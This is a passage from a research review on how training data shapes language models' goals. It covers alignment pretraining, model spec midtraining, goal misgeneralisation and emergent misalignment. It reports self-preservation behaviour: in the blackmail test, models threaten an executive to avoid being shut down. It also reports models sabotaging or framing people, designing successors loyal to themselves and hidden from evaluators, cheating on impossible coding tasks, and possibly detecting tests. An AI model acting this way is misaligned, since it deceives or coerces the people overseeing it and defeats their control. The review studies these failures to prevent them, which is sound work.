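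The two views are easier to reconcile if "reasoning" covers more than one skill. Ordinary text seems able to teach many of the individual steps, along with some sense of when people take them. There is much less evidence that it also teaches a model to keep going through a long problem, check its work and correct mistakes. Olmo 3 largely acquired that habit when it was trained on synthetic traces. Other models wrote those traces, so finding the habit's origin would require examining how those models learned it. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to pretrain a large model on text without any synthetic traces, apply the same reinforcement learning, and compare it over many attempts with a model that was trained on the traces.

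## Training experiments that add text about values

Editing Olmo 3's midtraining data changed what triggered its reasoning, and similar edits might change a model's goals. Many novels, films and research papers describe AI systems that deceive or overpower people. A base model learns from these how AIs tend to behave, and it might behave the same way once developers turn it into an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers and users want. The same mechanism could also help, since the persona selection model predicts that stories about admirable AIs will improve an assistant's behavior. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting the whole training corpus so that it conveys values from the first token, but it includes no experiments.

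### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter base model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text after a filter had removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

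The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

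| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

Only the top two rows concern what a model learns from ordinary writing. The model made fewer misaligned choices when it was trained on little text about AI, so what people write about AI seems to lead a model to predict worse behavior from AI. But a model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% may mean that the model had learned little about how an AI would act, rather than that it had learned to predict misbehavior.

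Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the misaligned action and explains why it won't take it. A model that has read almost nothing about such dilemmas has had no chance to learn those reasons.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the self-fulfilling account predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out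 of a model that has a clear idea of it.

Text about values doesn't seem to need to be included from the start of base training. A model trained on the good examples only in an extra stage at the very end of base training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout.

A model that picks the better of two written options may know how a good AI is supposed to behave without behaving that way itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tasks, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning. The good examples also did not protect models against the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause.

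### Tests further from the stories

The same kind of text had much less effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many tokens about badly behaved ones, and left a third alone. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

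On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models also chose well much more often than Tice's models did.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in chat form. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, with identifying details removed. On five of the tests, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the model trained without such documents.

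If stories about treacherous AIs improve behaviour about as much as stories about trustworthy ones, the model can't simply be copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about the subject may make alignment more salient to the model. It also raises the less welcome possibility that models trained on a lot of text about AI safety get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

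In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks. Some tasks gave them opportunities to break rules secretly, and others were impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The three models did equally well on average, so the added text had no measurable effect on behavior in these tests, although it had affected the models' answers to questions about behavior.

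### The blackmail test

Anthropic had more success with text that explains why an AI should behave well. Much of its evidence comes from the blackmail test, which Lynch and colleagues introduced in 2025 and OpenAI also adapted. The scenario is fictional, but the model isn't told so. The model works as an email agent for a company and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to have it wiped and replaced, and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, so the model has to notice for itself that it could threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the plan.

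Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasons that it can't serve American interests once it is gone, calls the threat "an ethical gray area", and decides that the stakes justify it. The model has learned the norm against blackmail but doesn't act on it.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4 models. Training meant to make the models behave well might have accidentally encouraged it, or training on other tasks might have. They favour the third, a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, without tools or emails. In an unfamiliar setting, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in such stories.

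One experiment supports this directly. In a related scenario, where the model can sabotage a rival's cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The name Claude seems to have made the model act more like the character that safety training had shaped, although it still misbehaved often under that name.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Better safety data reduced blackmail, but that doesn't show what caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model. But that run used tasks that target harmlessness, so the result doesn't rule out that training on coding or other work had contributed to the problem.

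### Reasons and advice

The obvious way to reduce misconduct is to train a model on many examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average misconduct across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
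| The AI resists and reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI refrained from misconduct in every example behind the second row, yet the model learned little from them. To get the better examples, the researchers added instructions such as a commitment to honesty and openness when they generated the answers, then removed the instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the AI's obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. (The reasoning here is part of the visible answer, not a separate reasoning trace.)

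The last row is the most interesting because its training examples look so unlike the test. A user might ask how to handle a situation where breaking a rule would help achieve something reasonable, while the AI has no goal of its own at stake and no tools to use. Training on this advice taught the model to act well when it faced a dilemma itself. In the blackmail scenario, a model trained this way considered threatening Kyle, rejected the idea as coercion and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

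The advice helped little, however, without the last step of preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct was 19%, compared with 22% before any of this training. The model therefore benefited mainly from seeing stated principles applied, which is very different from learning goals from ordinary text.

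The experiments also show that a narrow fix can easily look like a broad one. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. By the definitions used here, some of Sonnet 4.5's good conduct was surface imitation.

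Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text that contained no conversations with the model, namely documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about AIs who act on its values. Many of the stories involved ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. A large set of such text cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they were doing more than memorising it.

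Even so, these models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully adopting it.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The constitution documents might work because a model uses them to interpret its later training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two invented model specs (documents that describe how developers want a model to behave).

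Both specs included a preference for cream cheese over Brie, among other tastes in cheese. In the first spec, the reason for these tastes was the value of affordable things, and in the second it was a liking for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents discussing the first spec and another on documents discussing the second, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. On new subjects, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions about politics.

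This is a confound-then-deconfound test with added training on documents. The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so the difference between the copies must come from the documents. If the result holds generally, developers could use text to resolve an ambiguity in their examples.

Li and colleagues also wrote a more serious spec explaining why an AI should accept being shut down or replaced. Its reasons include the claim that fear of ending can distort judgment, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec and fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. In scenarios like the blackmail test, this cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and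 14%.

The advantage depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With far more fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, though both versions were close to zero by then.

Explanations also made models less likely to misuse their rules. In 20% of cases, Qwen2.5 models trained on a spec of bare rules reinterpreted their safety rules to justify doing harm. The rate was 12% when the spec gave more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the values behind the original ones.

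### Choosing a crew

In the cheese experiment, no training example contradicted the spec. Real post-training data contain mistakes and mixed incentives, so some examples will favour a motive the developers didn't intend. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of such examples.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk can act on either of two motives. Under the Coin motive, it picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under the Charter, it ignores price and considers only crews that have enough skill for the run, have any specialty the run requires, and have completed fewer than three runs that week. Among those crews, it picks the one with the fewest runs that year, using further rules to break ties.

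In one of their training examples, a run with difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. All five crews have the right specialty and have completed fewer than three runs that week. Adding up each crew's fees gives these totals:

| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

The correct answer is Kest, which is both the cheapest crew and the only one with enough skill. An example like this is ambiguous because both motives lead to the same choice. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the Coin motive would lead to Uvara, while the Charter would still lead to Kest.

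Baines and colleagues trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the Charter or clerks who maximise profit. A control copy read unrelated text. After some general chat training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples. In one condition, all the examples were ambiguous. In the others, the researchers replaced 164 of them (2%) with examples where the two motives led to different answers and the given answer matched one of them. The table shows how often each copy then chose the Charter's crew on new runs where the motives led to different choices.

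| Text the model had read | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With only ambiguous examples, the text largely determined the motive, much as in the cheese experiment. But 164 examples favouring Coin were enough to undo most of this effect. The model trained on the Charter text still chose the Charter's crew slightly more often than the control did, 13% of the time compared with 5%. Increasing the text to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%.

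The opposite change was less complete. When the 164 examples favoured the Charter, the model that had read about Coin still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's (46% to 38%). This was an exception, and smaller models switched in both directions. Most of these results come from a single training run.

The 2% figure is a misleading measure of how much these examples weigh against the rest of the text. As with the idealised Bayesian learner described earlier, only examples on which the two motives disagree count as evidence. All 164 of those favour Coin, so a learner that switches to Coin here is responding sensibly to the examples it has.

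This doesn't help a developer who wants the model to follow the Charter even when a few examples are mistaken. Someone who had adopted the Charter as a goal might dismiss the odd examples as errors, but the model generalized from them to all its behavior.

The Charter-trained model that had seen 164 Coin examples also still endorsed the Charter. Baines and colleagues compared it with the one that had seen none and found the two nearly the same in conversation. Both could state the Charter's rules, did so when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about equally likely to put rules before profit in unrelated situations. A developer who only talked to the models would have had little reason to suspect that one of them now usually chose the cheapest crew.

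The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the Charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 Coin examples, the model chose that crew less and less often as its price rose. It therefore failed to follow the Charter consistently both when its words had to match its actions and when following the Charter cost more.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they hope a model will apply a principle it has only read about. To test this, Baines and colleagues used examples that always followed the Charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents covered both of these rules, which were a limit of three runs a week and priority for crews that had deferred more often that quarter.

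On runs that depended on these two rules, training on text about the Charter raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. On the five rules that the examples did demonstrate, both models were nearly perfect with or without that text, so a few thousand examples were enough to teach those rules.

Even these modest gains may come partly from demonstration, because about half of the Charter documents worked through a specific case. When the researchers replaced worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank. In a separate experiment, they removed worked cases for every rule and trained Gemma 3 12B only on ambiguous examples. The model chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% after training on unrelated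 text.

A second invented setting gave a similar result. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the rules but not four others. This raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules from 76% to 91%, but lowered its use of the others from 75% to 50%, even though it had known them well enough to use them.

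### When rewards replace demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They took a finished reasoning model, Gemma 4 26B, and added the parameter changes that the Charter documents had produced in its base model. The model then chose crews for ambiguous runs and earned a reward for each correct answer, so it could earn full reward by following either motive.

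Without written reasoning, the model that had read about the Charter chose the Charter's crew only 8 percentage points more often than a control after reinforcement learning, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. This may be because reinforcement learning strengthens habits a model already has. Before this training, the model chose the cheapest crew in 32% of test cases and the Charter's crew in 26%.

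When the model could write out its reasoning, it had a moderate preference for the Charter after training on the midtraining documents, and reinforcement learning weakened this slightly. In many reasoning traces, the model used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in those documents, and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

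### Repeating the cheese and blackmail experiments

The Charter is an artificial set of rules, so Baines and colleagues also repeated Li's experiments. They pointed out that documents praising American culture might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without affecting how it learns from conversations about cheese. To separate the two effects, they measured how strongly each model expressed a value, T, with and without the documents and the cheese examples, and calculated

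[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. If the documents raise pro-American answers by 20 points whether or not the model learns from the cheese examples, the result is zero. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. In Llama, for example, the effect was 16 points for American culture but indistinguishable from zero for affordability. Text can therefore change how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but not reliably.

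In the blackmail scenarios, the spec documents kept their effect better than the Charter had. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on conversations that followed the spec, then repeated this with 2% of the answers rewritten to violate it. Misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in models trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% in models that weren't. The increases were similar, so the documents kept most of their advantage. With 20% of the answers rewritten to violate the spec, misconduct in the model trained on the documents reached 67%, about the same as before any training on the spec. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the answers were rewritten.

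### Why the results differ

The amount of added text can't explain why it worked in some experiments and not in others. Li's 41 million tokens had a large effect on blackmail, while the effect of a billion tokens about the Charter barely withstood 164 examples. Model size doesn't explain much either. Baines and colleagues found no effect in a 4-billion-parameter model and clear effects from 12 billion upwards, but Tice's documents worked in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and had little effect on OpenAI's more capable one.

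The kind of text probably matters more. Tice's documents, which OpenAI also used, mostly describe AIs making particular choices, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the reasons behind its values. OpenAI expects that other kinds of text might generalise better, and its negative result applies only to the kind it tried.

The values also differ in how much support they get from the rest of the training data. People have condemned blackmail in countless texts, but nothing outside the experiment explains why a crew with more deferrals should sail first. Documents about resisting blackmail may therefore strengthen a standard the model has already partly learned, while documents about the Charter have to create one. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world to exclude such help, so their main experiment may underestimate what text can do for familiar human values. The blackmail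 experiments may overestimate the effect of the added text, because the model also learned about blackmail from the rest of its training data. No study has yet compared a familiar value with an arbitrary one under the same training.

The training that follows the added text matters at least as much as the text itself. Tice's post-training included safety examples, and Li's fine-tuning demonstrated behavior that followed the spec. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the rewards in that run also discouraged harm. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems and did not reinforce the values in the documents. Text seems to have its most lasting effect when later training supports the same values, but much of the later training in commercial models rewards success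 at tasks.

The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the added documents. Tice's questions are very similar to them, while OpenAI's agentic tests aren't. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the ship runs are exactly what the Charter documents describe, and a few contrary examples still overrode the Charter.

Two of the studies are by companies testing their own models. Anthropic reported success with methods it had already adopted for Claude, and OpenAI reported that a method from outside the company didn't help one of its models. Li's work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme but used open models from other companies. Tice's team was led by a non-profit, Geodesic Research, and most of Baines's team worked at another organisation, Arcadia Impact, though the two papers share an author. Because Li and colleagues published their trained models, much of their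 data and their tests, Baines and colleagues could confirm the main blackmail results and show that the method was less robust to contrary examples than the original paper suggested. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the experiments on Claude in this way, because the company keeps the base models private.

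## Training experiments in which the examples fit more than one goal

When the ship clerk's examples fit two motives equally well, the text it had read beforehand largely determined which one it followed. Without such text, the motive a learner follows depends on its inductive bias and what it learned earlier. Researchers first studied this in game-playing agents, which learn only from rewards, not from text.

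### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the levels varied widely but the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

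In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend. Success rates can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun with 100,000 training levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage may have come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

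Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts.

A maze experiment fits that account less well. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. A learner that weighed the evidence ideally would probably have switched to following the cheese sooner.

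In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the agent's own bias.

A third rule, running to the wall at the end of the level, might also explain the CoinRun results. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right.

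It may seem odd to credit such a simple network with any goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a path τ through the game. One is that an agent pursuing some reward produced it, and the other is that a device with no goal did. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device)

In a small grid world, they used this to calculate a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. For a path that became random when the starting point moved, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

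### From bad code to hostile answers

A language model has already learned a great deal from human text before fine-tuning, so the goal it then learns can be much stranger. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models' output then sometimes included malicious advice on unrelated subjects or claims that AI should enslave humans. The training examples fit "write insecure code" and "harm people" equally well, and the models' behaviour partly followed the second. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Betley and colleagues' work later appeared in *Nature*.

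Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a carefully controlled replication in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 questions and answers about medicine, law or security. Another model had written the answers, which were subtly harmful. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and a different model graded the responses. The table shows the share of responses that were misaligned but coherent.

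| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

Copies that learned from good advice on the same subjects gave at most one misaligned answer in 240, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the effect. The effect was only partial, though, since most answers from the other copies were not misaligned either.

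In the most informative control, the user asks for the insecure code, for example to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. The code alone therefore can't produce the misalignment.

Training on harmless examples can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models gave some misaligned answers, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

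### Evidence about a character

The persona selection model accounts for both the insecure-code result and its control, but the results of training on odd tastes, such as a love of recorder solos, are harder to explain. Tan and colleagues suggest that the language model treats these tastes as a sign of bad intent too, but a theory that allows this explanation needs to predict such cases in advance.

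Some evidence for the theory comes from the networks' internal activity. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that one pattern of activity in GPT-4o was especially effective at making the model misaligned. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this pattern most strongly.

Vetter and colleagues looked for similar sources in a million web documents from the data for Olmo 3, because their four models' own pretraining data are not public. The patterns that produced misalignment in the four models responded to text about villains, domination and abuse, and some responded to sarcasm on almost any subject. A strong response doesn't prove that such documents created the pattern.

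The researchers then tested whether this human writing could cause misalignment. They fine-tuned models on the documents, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that run about a third of all answers were incoherent. Misalignment was higher when they trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the documents as inspiration. It reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents.

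Both the content and its presentation therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant rather than create a new one. If so, text in the form of an assistant's answers would do this more efficiently than a story about a villain. They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text made the difference. As far as they know, nobody has yet produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data.

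### Why the narrow lesson is harder

A second explanation is that training favours general misalignment because it is a better solution to the training problem. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* tested this by trying to train a model that gave bad medical advice and was otherwise normal.

Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was surprisingly difficult. After 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't prevent the general misalignment, even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Contrary examples corrected the CoinRun agent far more easily.

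The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × change in answers on other subjects

They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible answers. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so it could learn the narrow rule.

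They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's parameter changes up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes. To measure stability, they added noise to the changes, using the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the original change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution got worse faster than the general one at every noise level. Finally, they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, which turned into the general one.

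A model that is bad in general fits bad medical advice better than one trained to be bad only about medicine, which is odd. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because the narrow model must first recognise a medical question, and sometimes fails. Training penalises each answer by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a few very low probabilities can raise the average loss a lot. In an invented example, the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 97% of the questions but 0.001 on the 3% it fails to recognise. Its average probability is higher, at 0.92, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.26. Another commenter doubted that the model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and the post doesn't test this.

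A different comment pointed out that a model had written the bad advice by following a short instruction to be subtly harmful. The fine-tuned model may learn that instruction more easily than a rule about when to apply it. Results from such data may therefore exaggerate how broadly real mistakes would generalise.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give some further support to the idea that general misalignment is the better solution. They changed the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found none that fit the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better aligned.

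This explanation is compatible with the one about characters. "Be harmful" is a simpler rule than "be harmful about medicine" only for a learner that already has a compact representation of harmfulness. Pretraining on stories and arguments about bad people could provide one. The post's comparisons explain why training settles on the general solution, but not why models represent so many kinds of bad behaviour together.

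### How far the misalignment spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that explanations based on an evil persona obscure a simpler pattern. They averaged the activity that the training prompts produced in a model before fine-tuning. They then measured how far the activity for 822 other prompts lay from this average, and how harmful the model's answers to those prompts were after fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

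These figures describe groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, and an open question leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that they had instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relation between harm and distance from the training data, with correlations from −0.66 to 0.69. If fine-tuning had simply given the other models an evil character, distance shouldn't have mattered for them either, so the comparison is good evidence against a complete change of character. A weaker version of the theory, in which the context affects which character the model simulates, could fit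 the result, but it would have to predict where the bad character will appear.

The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. This suggests that the models had not adopted harm as a goal, since such a goal would probably depend little on the format of the examples.

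The measurements are also fragile. Adding random tokens to the end of a question should not change its meaning, but it made the harmfulness scores vary by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A language model assigned the scores, and they correlated with human ratings at only 0.60.

Reversing the effect can look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After equalising the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

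### The same answers after a different request

The educational control suggests a way to prevent unwanted generalisation. Tan and colleagues add an instruction to show the unwanted trait when they write the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. They call this inoculation prompting.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in all-capital Spanish. The model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added. Without that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead told the model during training that it always used capitals, it learned to speak Spanish in ordinary letters.

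The method also works against emergent misalignment. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The effect of the added instruction depends on its meaning. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code prevented most of the misalignment, while a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, researchers taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. The same answers can therefore teach a model different things depending on what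 it has already learned about the assistant giving them.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple account of the method in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In their account, training changes a trait only as much as needed to match the examples. Suppose 90% of the examples contain flattery and the model initially flatters 10% of the time, so training has to raise the rate by 80 percentage points. If an instruction to flatter already raises the rate to 85%, training has to add only 5 points. If half of those 5 points carry over when the instruction is absent, the model will flatter 12.5% of the time.

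The same reasoning implies that useful gains from training can also shrink when the instruction is removed. In a hypothetical case, training with the instruction also raises accuracy from 40% to 90%. If half of this gain carries over, accuracy without the instruction will be only 65%. In an actual experiment, Tan and colleagues found that asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to write in capitals.

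*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the related objection that a model may learn to show a trait only when the prompt resembles those in training, so changing the prompt between training and testing can make the trait seem to disappear. Tan's control instruction also changed the prompt but didn't help, which partly answers the objection. However, other instructions, including one that only mentioned writing code, could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Models trained on educational insecure code behaved similarly. Changing the request seems to limit where the bad behaviour appears without removing it entirely.

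Suppressing a bad trait also doesn't create the opposite good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer has to reject the claim and give the correct number, which inoculated models rarely did.

### Old bird names and bundles of traits

Betley and colleagues later found that generalisation can be just as broad when morality isn't involved. In their work on "weird generalization", they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889.

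Marks and colleagues interpret this as evidence about a character, since someone who uses those names probably lives in that century. The model might instead have inferred the date of the document without simulating any particular person. In either case, the examples contained only bird names, so the model must have learned the connection between the names and the number of states during pretraining.

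Traits seem to come in bundles in human text, so a language model trained on a few examples of one trait can learn the rest. This inductive bias is very different from that of the CoinRun agent, which learned a substitute that was easier to learn than the real goal. The language models learned something much broader than their examples. Such bundling can extend good behaviour as well as bad, which also explains how training on ethical advice could improve Claude's conduct in the blackmail scenario.

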